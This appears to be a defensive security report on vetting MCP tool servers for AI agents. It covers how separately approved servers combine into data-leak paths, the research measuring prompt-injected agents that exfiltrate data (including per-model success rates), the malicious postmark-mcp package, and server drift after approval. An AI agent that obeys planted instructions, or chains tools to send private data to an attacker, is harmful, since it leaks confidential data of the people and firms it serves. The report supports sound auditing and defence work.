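Consider a fictional engineering firm that keeps its drawings, contracts and bids in an online document service and shares some project folders with clients. Its IT team has written an MCP server with four tools, for searching, reading, creating and sharing documents. The team submits this declaration:

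| Question | The IT team's answer |
|---|---|
| What do the tools do? | Search for, read, create and share documents |
| What data do they touch? | Drawings, contracts and bids |
| What data can leave the company? | None |
| Can outsiders write any of the text? | No, only staff write documents |
| Whose permissions does the server use? | The employee's, for reading, editing and sharing |
| Which hosts does it contact? | The document service and an error-reporting service |
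| Who is responsible for it? | The IT team, with someone on call |

The team answered honestly but got two questions wrong. It thought the question about data leaving meant downloads, and forgot that clients upload files to the shared folders. The reviewer sends the declaration back for correction and asks for evidence about each tool.

| Tool | Question | Evidence requested | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
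| Search | Can outsiders write text that it returns? | Results for a phrase in a file that a test client uploaded | Yes, the results include the client's text |
| Read | Does the text go anywhere else? | A recording of traffic while the tool reads fake files, including one that causes an error | Part of the file goes to the error-reporting service when a read fails |
| Create | Who can open the new document? | New files in a private folder and a client folder, and an attempt to open both from an outside account | The model chooses the folder, and the client can open anything in the shared one |
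| Share | Who can get access, and what does the employee see first? | The code that sets the recipient, a test with an outside account and a screenshot of the approval prompt | Any address works, and the prompt shows the file's ID but not its title |

The reviewer could approve the whole server, approve some tools, set conditions, limit the server to certain staff, send it back or reject it. Approving the whole server would be hard to defend, because instructions in a client's file could lead an agent to find a confidential bid and share it with a competitor with this server alone. Rejecting the server would leave staff without the search tool, which may be the main reason they wanted it.

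The reviewer approves the search and read tools, provided the IT team stops sending document text in error reports and repeats the traffic test. The create tool can be added once the server's code always saves new files to the employee's private folder. The share tool is excluded, and the team has to remove the sharing permission from the access token, since removing a tool from the list doesn't change what the token allows. If the document service can't separate editing from sharing, the reviewer should record that the token still allows file sharing.

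The firm's bid managers object because they share files with clients every week. The IT team shouldn't settle this alone, since its members wouldn't bear the loss if a bid leaked. The head of the bids department could accept the risk in writing for a small group, or the managers could keep sharing files by hand.

The registry entry records the server's version, the three approved tools and their descriptions, the fixed folder, the owner, the test results and the reason for leaving out the share tool. It should also record that the search and read tools give an agent both private files and text from outsiders, because an employee may connect the same agent to a server that can send email.

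## Why can servers that each pass review leak data together?

The engineering firm's reviewer now has three more servers to examine. The first reads web pages and has no access to private data. It opens only addresses the employee has typed, so an agent can't hide data in an address. The second looks up project costs in a database that only the finance team can write to, so it returns no text from outsiders, and it can't send anything. The third sends email but can't read the inbox, so it has no data of its own to send. The reviewer has good reason to approve each of them.

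An employee then connects all three to one agent and asks it to summarise a supplier's web page, where an attacker has planted instructions. The agent follows them, looks up the firm's costs for a current bid and emails the figures to the attacker. Every call is valid, and every server works as documented. Together the servers give the agent the lethal trifecta, although none has it alone.

### A link that appears in no source code

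The model copied the costs from one server's result into the arguments of a call to a different server because of text it had just read. This is a tool chain, a sequence of calls in which a later call uses data or state that an earlier one produced. None of the three servers called another, so a reviewer could read all of their code without finding the connection.

Code analysers have the same difficulty, because they normally trace data by following calls from one function to the next. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that MCP tools are separate entry points, and that the model or the user decides their order while the agent is running. Two tools that can leak data together may therefore have no call between them.

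The protocol keeps servers separate, but their results enter the same model context, which doesn't track the server each piece of text came from, as *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) points out.

Checking the messages between host and server wouldn't help either. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) works through a similar chain, from a web page to a local file and out over the network, in which no message is malformed. Hardening each server limits the damage that one server can do, but it doesn't address what can happen when an agent combines two working servers. *AgentRFC* (2026) reaches a similar result using mathematical models of agent protocols working together. The models broke security rules in 20 ways that analysing each protocol individually would not have revealed. This is evidence about what can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

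### How many public servers supply a part

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, studied how common the parts of such a leak are. They collected 1,360 servers with 12,230 tools from two public catalogues and a list on GitHub, keeping only servers packaged to run directly. Their software, MCP-SEC, gave a language model all of a server's tool descriptions and parameter lists. The model labelled tools that could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out, and three people checked its answers. This stage flagged 5,666 tools.

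MCP-SEC then tried the flagged tools in Cursor, a coding application that acts as an MCP host. For each tool, it entered a request naming the tool and recorded what the agent did. Where possible, the researchers planted fake secrets or marked outside text so they could recognise either in the record. A tool counted as able to send data, for example, only if the agent called it with private data in its arguments. This stage confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of the total, on 370 servers. Some tools and servers appear in more than one row of the table.

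| What the tool does | Confirmed tools | Servers with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| Any of these | 1,062 | 370 |

More than four-fifths of the flagged tools (4,604 of 5,666) dropped out between the two stages. Zhao and colleagues don't break down the loss by cause, but misread descriptions can explain only a small part of it. The reviewers upheld 85.5% of the model's labels, so even if all of the model's mistakes were among the 5,666, they would account for only about 820 of the lost tools.

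Much of the rest probably arises because other people's servers are hard to run. About 30% of the servers needed accounts the researchers couldn't get, for example because sign-up required a credit card check or a corporate customer. Others depended on a database, a desktop application or other software that was difficult to set up at scale, and several didn't run reliably even when set up correctly. A company that pays for the service behind a server has the account the researchers lacked. For an auditor, 1,062 is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate.

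Only two servers had confirmed tools of all three kinds. A marketplace that rejected only servers with all three would have accepted the other 368. The three kinds of tool also tend to come from different kinds of server, which a developer could easily want to use together. Information-retrieval servers most often brought in outside text, software-development servers most often read private data, and communication and email servers most often sent data out.

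However, the figure of two looks too low. Zhao and colleagues confirmed that only 3 of the 54 communication and email servers bring in outside text, although anyone can write to an inbox. Missing accounts may explain part of the low count, but they confirmed sending tools on 20 servers in the same category. An auditor should label a tool that reads mail as a source of both private data and outside text.

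### Do agents complete the chain?

An agent that has all the tools an attack needs won't necessarily combine them, so Zhao and colleagues built ten tool chains and attacked them. Nine were random combinations of tools from three different servers, drawn from a mostly popular selection. The tenth used three tools from one Microsoft 365 server. In each test, the user made a routine request that led the agent to planted instructions. The researchers set Cursor to run tool calls without asking for approval and tried each chain ten times.

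Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain, with 8 leaks in 10 attempts, fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email through Gmail. The chain that never worked read a web page, looked up a work plan and tried to publish it as the name of a folder in a record-collecting service.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model is easier to lead through tools whose functions fit together. If so, random pairing may understate the risk at a company, since staff tend to connect servers that are useful together. However, several of the chains ended by creating an issue or a page in a work-tracking service, and the data would have stayed inside a company that lets no outsiders into that service.

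The researchers then tried the web page, file and email chain in five hosts. They tested six named models and Cursor's automatic model setting, using three wordings of the planted instructions and making five attempts at each combination. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts. DeepSeek R1 leaked the data in 75% of attempts and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 71%. Every host leaked data with at least one model.

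Whether a model leaked data sometimes depended heavily on the host. GPT-4.1 leaked in 9 of 15 attempts in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but in only 3 of 60 attempts in the other four hosts. Zhao and colleagues describe each model as behaving similarly across hosts, which is roughly true of the other models. Still, a company's test of a model in one application may not predict whether it will leak data in another.

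These models are well behind the best of late 2026, and the two most resistant were among the newest at the time. The results are therefore most useful to a company that still lets staff choose older or cheaper models. They also apply to agents that never ask the user for approval. Zhao and colleagues cite usage figures in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced users approve everything automatically.

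### Chains inside one server

A single server can also contain a chain that a tool-by-tool review would miss. Zha and colleagues built SCAN-MCP to find such chains and ran it on 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools.

SCAN-MCP first matches each tool's name with the code that runs it. A language model then summarises what each tool takes in and what it can affect. For every ordered pair of tools on a server, the model judges whether the first could supply input to the second, for example by writing a file that the second reads, or could otherwise make the second possible. SCAN-MCP then uses fixed rules to find sequences of up to four tools that begin with untrusted input and end in a potentially harmful operation. For each remaining sequence, the model drafts a test and describes the result to expect if the problem is real.

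The result was 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) concerned chains. The researchers sampled 100 servers and tried to reproduce all 150 of their reports in an isolated test environment. They confirmed 124. They also ran four other methods on the same servers.

| Method | Single-tool reports confirmed | Chain reports confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 27 of 141 | None reported |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 70 of 191 | None reported |
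| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 0 of 2 | None reported |
| A language model given the raw code | 58 of 118 | 6 of 8 |
| SCAN-MCP | 105 of 130 | 19 of 20 |

For each of the 19 confirmed chains, the researchers also tested the final tool alone, from the same starting state and with the same privileges. They tried repeating calls and encoding the inputs. The harmful effect never occurred, so a reviewer who tested only the final tool in each chain would have missed it.

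One of the chains was in a server that controls a web browser. Its tools can open a page, click on it and upload a file. In the test, the agent opened a site the attacker controlled, clicked its button for choosing a file and uploaded a private file from the user's computer. The first two calls determined who would receive the file, even though opening pages and clicking seem to affect only the browser and uploading is ordinary on a website. When Zha and colleagues reported this to the vendor of a widely used browser server, the vendor at first considered it out of scope. About two weeks later, an update to how the server handled file paths fixed the problem.

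In another case, one tool on a server refused to run certain dangerous commands but checked only the text of the command itself. A second tool on the same server could save a script containing a forbidden command, and the first tool would then run the script because the command to launch it passed the check.

Many of the 8,422 reported chains would let an attacker run commands or change files without sending any data out. The total also includes repeats, and grouping similar reports reduces it to 6,848. The 95% confirmation rate comes from only 20 reports, covering chains from nine or ten servers, none of which had 50 or more tools. Servers that large produced 31% of all the chain reports, so nobody knows how many of those would be confirmed.

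SCAN-MCP also misses chains. When the researchers switched off the filters that remove weakly supported reports, they got 96 chain reports. They confirmed 27, including the original 19, so the filters had discarded at least eight real chains. For an exfiltration audit of a few important servers, the longer list may be worth the extra checking.

The tests were also easier in one respect than those in MCP-SEC, because analysts called the tools themselves. The results therefore show what the tools can do in sequence, but not whether planted text would lead an agent to call them that way.

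SCAN-MCP looks for chains only within one server, which is its biggest limitation for a marketplace. Zha and colleagues leave chains across servers to future work because data can pass between servers through files, web requests, prompts and credentials, which makes the analysis harder to scale and repeat. SCAN-MCP could examine the engineering firm's web, cost and mail servers and report nothing, even though the three together could still leak data.

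### A weather server that asked for a bank balance

An earlier demonstration did pass data from one server to another, although one of the servers was hostile. In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) added fewer than 25 lines of code to the example weather server from MCP's official documentation. The code added a tool that sent "research data" to a free web service. It also added a prompt template, which is a ready-made request that a server offers to users. The template described the user's bank balance as helpful for weather advice, since it might affect whether to suggest a taxi or a bus.

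One of the researchers connected this server to Claude Desktop along with a legitimate server for his own account at Monzo, a British bank. He then used the weather server's template to ask for a forecast. Claude found the bank server's balance tool, called it and passed the result to the weather server's new tool. The balance of £1,469.36 appeared on the web service with his location and the time.

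The weather server never contacted the bank. It had no password for the account and didn't need one, because the agent already had access. The bank server worked correctly, and tightening its code would have made no difference.

This case is limited evidence about approved servers. The weather server's published material showed both the template and the sending tool, so a competent reviewer should have rejected it. Claude Desktop also asked for confirmation before every call, and the researcher accepted each time because the demonstration assumed a careless user. Croce and South report one successful run and no success rate. The case does show that a reviewer can't call a server safe merely because it has no outbound channel of its own, since its data can leave through another server the employee connects.

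### Looking at all the tools together

Toxic flow analysis, which Invariant Labs (2025) introduced in July 2025, is meant to find these paths before an agent uses them. The scanner reads the host's settings to identify the connected servers, so it examines the combination a user actually has.

Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes software that builds a graph of the orders in which an agent could call its tools. The software also notes how far each tool's content can be trusted, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. It then looks for sequences that would break a security rule and scores each one. It can use records from running agents as well as the list of tools.

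The data-leak rule in Invariant Labs' scanner documentation matches the lethal trifecta, in which tools give an agent untrusted content, private data and a way to send data out. In a case that Snyk describes, an agent could read Jira tickets, open local files and make web requests. Data could have leaked in the same way if the agent had read public pull requests instead of tickets, or a database instead of files.

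The result depends on the labels. In the Snyk ebook *Securing the MCP Servers Ecosystem*, Tal counts a Slack message with link previews as a way for data to leave the company. If a reviewer overlooked the previews, the analysis would miss that path. Neither announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and Snyk sells related products, so a company should try the method on combinations it already understands.

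### The arithmetic for a catalogue of 40 servers

In an invented catalogue of 40 approved servers, 12 only bring in outside text, 15 only read private data, 8 only send data out and 5 do none of these things. A leak requires one server of each of the first three kinds, so 12 × 15 × 8 = 1,440 combinations of three servers can leak data. That is nearly 15% of the 40 × 39 × 38 ÷ 6 = 9,880 possible combinations of three.

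Testing the servers one at a time, or in all 780 possible pairs, would find none of these paths, because no two of these servers have all three capabilities between them. Approving one more sending server adds 12 × 15 = 180 paths, and reviewing that server on its own would not reveal them.

Instead of listing the triples, a reviewer can label each server once by answering three yes-or-no questions: does it return text that outsiders can write, does it read private data, and can it send data out? The whole catalogue needs 120 answers, and each new server adds three. When an employee connects servers to an agent, software combines their labels and checks whether all three capabilities are present.

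The same check works for servers with more than one label. The engineering firm's document server already has two of the three labels, so adding any sending server completes a path. If the marketplace exposes only some of a server's tools, the reviewer should label those tools rather than the whole server.

The labelling itself should not take long. Manual checks in the MCP-SEC study took an average of about nine and a half minutes per server, so 40 servers would take a little over six hours. The recipient test and the outside-account test described earlier would take longer, but the reviewer needs those results anyway.

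*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that every MCP server be required to publish labels of this kind, covering how confidential its data is, whether its output is trustworthy and what the tool can do. The protocol currently offers only optional hints. The paper acknowledges that a company can probably trust labels on its own tools but would need some form of certification for other people's. An internal marketplace can provide that certification by assigning its own labels during review and ignoring the developer's.

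### How much useful work the check would flag

The simple label check would flag a lot of ordinary work. If an employee connected five of the 40 invented servers at random, all three labels would be present about half the time, rising to about 90% with ten servers. Real staff don't choose at random, and someone who wants an agent to do a whole job is likely to pick servers that complement each other.

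A salesperson might ask an agent to read a customer's website, look up the customer's past orders and send a follow-up email. That request needs all three capabilities, and the labels are the same whether the email goes to the customer or to an attacker. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) argues that researchers should count a leak only when they can show which data moved, where it went and whether anyone had authorised it. Finding all three labels in a session is a reason to look more closely, but it is much weaker evidence than that.

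Blocking every flagged combination would lose a company a large share of the benefit of connecting several servers. *Breaking the Protocol* compared asking the user before data moves between servers with forbidding such movement. The strict rule reduced attack success from 31.7% to 8.7%, but it also cut the agent's utility score from 87.4% to 61.8%.

With more precise labels, the system blocks less legitimate work. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) tested a tool that returns both public and confidential data. When the researchers labelled everything it returned as confidential, the agent completed none of its public posts and the system blocked three attempts. When they labelled each call separately, the agent completed two posts and the system blocked one. The test is tiny, but many company tools return the same mixture, such as a document server that holds both press releases and contracts.

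*ChainCaps* (2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and its servers and tracks where each piece of data may go. On harmless tasks chosen to be difficult, it raised false alarms 45% of the time. Clearing its records whenever the agent started a new task reduced this to 20%. This is safe only if the agent's context is cleared too, because a hostile instruction from the last task could otherwise remain there.

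ChainCaps also replaces a single "may leave" label with a list of the kinds of destination each piece of data may go to. If order data were allowed into email but not into web requests, the salesperson's email would go through, but the agent couldn't post the orders on a website. The list wouldn't stop an email to the wrong person unless it also distinguished between recipients. With five kinds of destination, the program stores five yes-or-no entries for each piece of data, whereas a system with one label for every combination would need 2⁵, or 32, labels.

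The arithmetic suggests that a reviewer should spend the most effort on sending servers. In the invented catalogue, restricting one sending server so that it can't reach outsiders removes 180 paths, while removing one source of outside text removes 120 and removing one source of private data removes 96. Sending servers matter most here because there are fewest of them. They were also the rarest kind in MCP-SEC's count, so the same may hold in many real catalogues. The later discussion of controls covers whether to restrict such a tool permanently or only in sessions that have all three labels.

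### Is the design at fault, or the servers?

People disagree about whether these leaks come from a flawed design or from badly built servers. After the Atlassian demonstration, Willison wrote that any MCP server that combines the three ingredients is "insecure by design", and that it was hard to know what Atlassian could fix. He recommended stopping the server from posting replies that an attacker could see, unless a person confirmed each one.

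In Microsoft's account of its internal programme, security engineer Swetha Kumar takes the opposite view. She says of MCP that "the problem is not the inherent design" and blames improper server implementations, any one of which can expose a company's data. Microsoft therefore vets each server separately, though its plans mention extending consent prompts to chains of several tools.

Some evidence supports Kumar's position. More than two-thirds of SCAN-MCP's reports concerned a single tool, and many of those were ordinary programming mistakes. In the browser server, changing one tool was enough to fix the reported leak, so better code can even break a chain.

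Data can also leak when every server works properly. Zhao and colleagues assumed that every server was secure by itself, and 36 of their 100 attempts still succeeded. The GitHub demonstration needed no bug in the server either. *MCP Tools*, an Elastic Security Labs article by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, attributes the leak to an architectural and permission flaw, in which an agent with broad access acts on untrusted text.

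*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a review of published attacks and defences. It identifies which part of an MCP system is best placed to stop each attack, and finds that most existing defences concentrate on tools, while the host has much less protection. That matters for chains because the host is the part that can see calls to several servers. The review doesn't measure how often attacks happen, so it can't show which kind of flaw causes more harm.

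Microsoft has since moved closer to Willison's view. In Microsoft (2026), its incident responders describe an invoice-checking agent that sends financial records to an attacker through an approved outside server. Each action is legitimate on its own, and the responders locate the vulnerability in the trust boundary between systems. However, someone changes the outside server's tool description after approval, so the example isn't purely one of benign servers leaking data in combination.

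Part of the disagreement is about what "implementation" covers. Kumar also says developers are responsible for configuring which tools an agent can see. If that includes choosing which servers to combine, Kumar and Willison would want much the same precautions. But for data leaks, Willison's description is more useful to a reviewer because it doesn't imply that fixing each server is enough. His argument about one server also applies to a session with several.

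Someone therefore has to approve the combination of servers, and a server's developer can't do that without knowing what else the employee has connected. A company that groups tools into bundles, as DoorDash does, could label and approve each bundle as a unit. The approval would be valid only as long as employees couldn't add another server to the same agent.

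## How long does an approval stay valid?

An approval stays valid until something the reviewer relied on changes. A review describes a server as it was that day, and any later change in its tools, code, operator or location is called drift. An approval could last years if the company runs its own frozen copy of the program, but only an afternoon if the server runs on someone else's computers.

### What can change after the review

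*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways a server can become malicious after an audit. Its developer can rewrite a tool's description, alter the code behind an unchanged tool or redirect requests to a different address. An attacker can take over a component the server depends on. The change can also happen in small steps, none alarming on its own.

Other changes involve no bad intent. A developer may sell the server or forget to renew its domain. The services behind a server also change. If a chat service switches on link previews, a harmless posting tool becomes an outbound channel even though nobody has changed the server.

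How much of this a company controls depends mostly on where the server runs.

| What changes | Local server with a fixed version | Remote server |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, descriptions and parameters | Normally only when the company installs a new version | At any time, though the company can see the new list |
| Server code and its components | Only when the company installs a new version | At any time, out of the company's sight |
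| Operator | A new owner can't alter the installed copy | A new owner controls the running service |
| Domain | Matters only if the server contacts it | Whoever holds the domain receives the requests |
| Services the server calls | At any time | At any time |

With a local server, the reviewer can read the same code that staff will run. The reviewer of a remote server sees only its responses. The code it runs may differ entirely from its public repository, as a researcher at the security company OX Security points out in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026). Even if the two match during the review, the operator can replace the running code an hour later.

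A local server gives this protection only if the company fixes the version. Many set-up instructions configure the host to fetch the newest release whenever it starts the server, so the code can change overnight on every laptop.

### The postmark-mcp case, September 2025

The email delivery service Postmark publishes the code for its MCP server on GitHub. An outside developer copied that code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript packages. The security company Koi found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 sent email as they should, but version 1.0.16 added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every message, so he received a hidden copy. The agent called the same tool as before and got the same report of success.

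The Hacker News (2025) dates the package's first upload to 15 September and the malicious version, 1.0.16, to 17 September. Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. The developer had already deleted the package by then, so the malicious version was on npm for eight days at most. Deleting the package didn't remove existing installations, which continued to copy mail.

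Koi writes of tools that earn trust over months before they turn. Here the fifteen harmless versions covered about two days.

Nobody knows how much mail the developer received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, but admits that this is guesswork. It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, and that each of the resulting 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, some of which may have been made by automated systems that sent no mail.

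Koi's software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, and Koi's researchers then read the code. Koi sells that software, but the case supports checking for changes in behaviour. A company that had approved version 1.0.15 and blocked automatic updates would have been safe from this change. Comparing tool descriptions with an approved copy would have missed it, since by Koi's account the extra line of code was the only change.

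Looking for the package in Postmark's own documentation is a more routine check, and it would have worked on the first day. Postmark had never published its server on npm, so a reviewer would have found no reason to trust the package.

Checking the publisher doesn't help when an attacker gets into a genuine package. In November 2025, a self-spreading program put token-stealing code into the MCP server package of Postman, an unrelated company that makes API tools, according to *MAL-2025-190909* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws. A company that had pinned an earlier version would have been protected in that case too.

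### How often servers change

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) measured drift across the official public MCP registry. A snapshot from August 2026 held 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan made 37,160 comparisons between consecutive versions, covering the three things the registry records: the server's description, its packages and its remote addresses.

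Just over half of the 8,900 servers (4,547) changed at least one of these. In 40.6%, the change was silent: the description or the destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. This is less serious than it sounds, because any rewording of the description counts as silent, even a corrected spelling mistake, and 36.4% of the servers had a reworded description.

The changes that matter most for security are rarer. In 370 servers, or 4.2%, the remote address moved to a different host while the server kept its name, and the protocol didn't notify installed clients. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves was malicious and expects most to be routine migrations. The 370 therefore deserved a second look, but the study didn't establish how many of them exposed anyone's data.

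The percentages also leave out the 12,743 servers with a single version. Across the whole registry, 21% of servers changed something and 1.7% moved to another host. But the registry doesn't store tool definitions, so this census couldn't detect a server adding a sharing tool or a recipient field. Its figures are therefore weak evidence of how often tools change.

Of the servers that changed, half first did so on the day they appeared and three-quarters within a week, presumably because developers were correcting their first release. A reviewer who waits two weeks before looking at a new server will avoid some repeated work. That wait would also have delayed any review of postmark-mcp until after Koi exposed it, ten days after its first upload.

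Kraishan also scanned the code of 6,699 of the servers that had several versions. Those with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious security finding. Careless development may well cause both. A manual check confirmed only 56% of 294 findings from the scanner. Most of its serious findings concerned servers open to the network without a login, not tools that share data. Still, a company with many servers to recheck could start with those that keep changing.

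### What an outsider can see of a remote server

Koi could catch postmark-mcp because anyone can download and compare the versions of an npm package. Outsiders can inspect much less of a remote server. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote servers from the official registry and the hosting company Smithery, but could reach only 76. Of those, 63 required a login before showing their tools, 6 failed in other ways, and 7 let anyone read the tool list.

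An outsider could read the other servers' catalogue entries and find out whether they responded, whether they required a login and which network their addresses belonged to. The network doesn't always show where a server is hosted. Sohail found that 65 of the 76 addresses belonged to Cloudflare, which hosts some servers itself but also relays traffic for servers hosted elsewhere.

The logins are good security, and a company with an account can still read the tools. But they keep out independent researchers, who might otherwise notice a change and warn everyone. Sohail proposes a public log of tool definitions that operators could add to but not delete from, modelled on the existing logs for website certificates. Such a log would show when a tool gains a new parameter, but not when the code behind an existing parameter changes.

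Sohail's sample is small compared with the 12,520 MCP services found within four days in April 2026 by Censys, a company that maps internet-connected systems (*MCP Servers on the Internet*, 2026). Sohail's study dates its data to June 2025, which is doubtful because the oldest record Kraishan found in the official registry is from September 2025.

### Addresses that no longer lead anywhere

OX Security looked at where public servers send their traffic. It collected 15,465 listings and reduced them to 5,095 different hostnames, the part of a web address that identifies a computer or service. About 117 of these (2.3%) no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could buy for $4 to $12 a year.

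Whoever bought a server's domain would receive requests from every agent still set up to use it, including whatever those agents put in their tool calls. The buyer could also send back hostile text or a new list of tools. Nothing on the victim's side would have changed, and the reviewer's notes would still show the right address.

Another 0.45%, around 23 hostnames, used services that make a program on a personal computer reachable from the internet, so a company's data might be passing through a laptop in somebody's home.

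OX sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Accounts of the survey also differ on how many registries it covered. The Hacker News article, written by an OX researcher, gives five, while Muncaster (2026), in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*, gives three: the official registry, GitHub's, and the marketplace of the coding assistant Cline. Both give the same listing and hostname totals. Six domains is a tiny number, but checking for the problem takes almost no effort because domain expiry dates are usually public.

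### Fixing the version

Pinning means installing only the exact version the company reviewed. A stricter form also records a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the package's contents, so that an altered file fails the check even if its version number is the same. The pin has to cover the server's components as well, or a hostile update to one of them will get in even if the server itself has not changed. Remote servers have no package to pin, so Kraishan recommends recording the approved host and warning the user when it changes.

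Pinning would have stopped both npm attacks from reaching companies that had approved an earlier version. It also holds back security fixes, so someone has to watch for those and review each update before installing it. Pinning freezes only the part of the system that the company holds. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated tool calls at intervals over 77 days and found seven tools whose behaviour had drifted, although the version pin showed no change.

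### Comparing tools with the approved copy

The host or a gateway can save the approved tool definitions and compare them with the current ones, as Microsoft's internal catalogue does for descriptions. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that Microsoft's guidance for Azure customers also recommends this. This comparison works for both local and remote servers, and it's the only one of these checks that catches a new recipient field on a remote server before an agent uses it.

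The comparison has to include the tool's parameters. *SchemaCaps* (2026) describes a test server that changed its file-reading tool during a session. The new version dropped a restriction on which files it could open and added a field for a webhook address, but kept the old name and description. Mcp-scan, the Invariant Labs scanner, gave no warning in the version tested because it fingerprinted only the description.

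An earlier approval may still apply after a tool changes. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, ties a user's approval to the tool's name, so the approval remains valid when the tool's parameters change. Claude Code's documentation suggests Claude Code does the same. *SchemaCaps* couldn't determine what Claude Desktop and Cursor do. A company that relies on employees to approve calls should therefore test whether approvals carry over in its own host, particularly since OX found that one "always allow" permission also covered later requests for sensitive files.

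Requiring a new approval whenever any part of a tool's definition changes creates a lot of work. On the tool histories in *SchemaCaps*, this rule would have required 2,004 new approvals, 807 of them for changes to a description or title only. Requiring approval only for changes to input parameters would have reduced the total by 40%, to 1,197, but it would miss changes to the description, where hidden instructions to the model usually appear. A sensible compromise is to have software screen wording changes and send a person only the suspicious ones, along with every parameter change.

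*SchemaCaps* requires new approval only when a change widens what a tool accepts. Its method would let through a server that added new behaviour while rewording a description or narrowing the inputs. Comparing tool definitions, however strictly, cannot reveal new code behind an unchanged definition.

### Testing again

A company can repeat its traffic and outside-account tests whenever a server changes, and on a schedule for remote servers that might change without notice. *ProbeID* suggests that some of this testing can be automated. In a simulation of a trusted server turning hostile, its check cut the share of calls returning corrupted values from 6.3% to 1.7%.

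A value is corrupted here if the honest server wouldn't have returned it, so the measure is poorly suited to detecting exfiltration. Postmark-mcp returned nothing unusual while it copied the mail. To catch it, a tester would have had to send a message and check the mail service's own log for the extra recipient.

Repeated tests also raise false alarms. *ProbeID* initially counted ten changed tools but excluded three, one of them because the computer running the test had changed, not the server. A weekly test can also leave a leak open for seven days.

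### What the July 2026 specification changed for reviewers

The 28 July 2026 version of MCP makes tool lists easier to compare. A server may still change its list over time and show different tools to users with different permissions, but it must not vary the list between connections. If two requests with the same permissions get different lists, either the tools changed in between or the server is breaking the rules. Servers should also keep their tools in a stable order, so that reordering doesn't cause false alarms for the reviewer.

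The company still has to check for changes itself. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a server offering change notices send one when its tool list changes, and then only to clients that have asked for them. A dishonest operator can withhold the notice.

Each tool list now also carries a time, in milliseconds, for which a client may treat its copy as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this "a freshness hint, not a guarantee", since the tools can change before the time is up. The specification's example is five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* says that the default in the official Python toolkit is zero and that clients may ignore the hint. Software that checks for drift should always request a new list, because a stored copy may not show a recent change.

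Before MCP removed sessions, a gateway could inspect a server when a session opened and let the rest of the session through. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the gateway now has to inspect every call. The specification makes this slightly easier by requiring each request to a remote server to carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can refuse an unapproved tool without reading the rest of the message. It still has to read the arguments to detect a new parameter or an outsider's address.

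Reviewers should also test whether a tool asks the user for more information. A server can respond to a call with such a request, and the client then repeats the call with the user's reply attached. The specification's example is a request for a GitHub username. Servers could also make these requests before July, through a different mechanism. Tool definitions have no field for declaring them, so after approval a server could start asking for, say, a customer's account number without changing its tool list.

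Model Context Protocol lists no signature, fingerprint or version number for tool definitions among the July changes. Each result now includes the server's name, but the server supplies that name and two servers can use the same one. The approved copy in the company's catalogue is therefore still the reviewer's best evidence of what a server used to offer.

### When the engineering firm has to look again

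The engineering firm from the earlier examples can set different rules for different servers. Its own IT team wrote the document server, so that code changes only with a release, and each release can trigger the traffic and outside-account tests. If an outside company runs the web-page server, the firm has to fetch that server's tool list every day and suspend any tool whose parameters have changed until someone has read the changes.

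Some changes don't trigger a new review, such as when a client joins a shared folder or the person responsible for a server leaves the firm. An expiry date on each approval, perhaps six months away, makes somebody check for these changes. But a company that relied on expiry dates alone would usually discover an attack as quick as postmark-mcp too late.

A change to one server can also invalidate the approval of a combination of servers. Suppose the web-page server, which opened only addresses typed by the employee, gains a setting that lets the model write the address. It can now send data out as well as bring in outside text. In the invented catalogue of 40 servers, no two could complete the lethal trifecta before this update. Now the web-page server completes it with any of the 15 servers that read private data. The reviewer therefore has to recheck every combination that includes the web-page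 server.

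## What can be done with a useful tool that can also leak data?

The engineering firm's bid managers still want an agent to share files with clients. From strictest to loosest, the reviewer can refuse the server, remove the tool, split reading and writing into separate servers, restrict the recipients, limit what the credentials allow, require confirmation, or allow the tool and log its use. A company can combine these options and add controls that take effect only when a session becomes risky.

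### Refusing the server or removing the tool

Refusing a server closes every channel that runs through it, but staff also lose its harmless tools. Some may install the server anyway, which leaves the company with the same channels and no record of them. Refusal makes most sense when the reviewer doesn't trust the developer, because most of the looser options depend on the server's code doing only what the developer says it does. For example, a server that secretly copies documents will keep copying them after the company removes its share tool.

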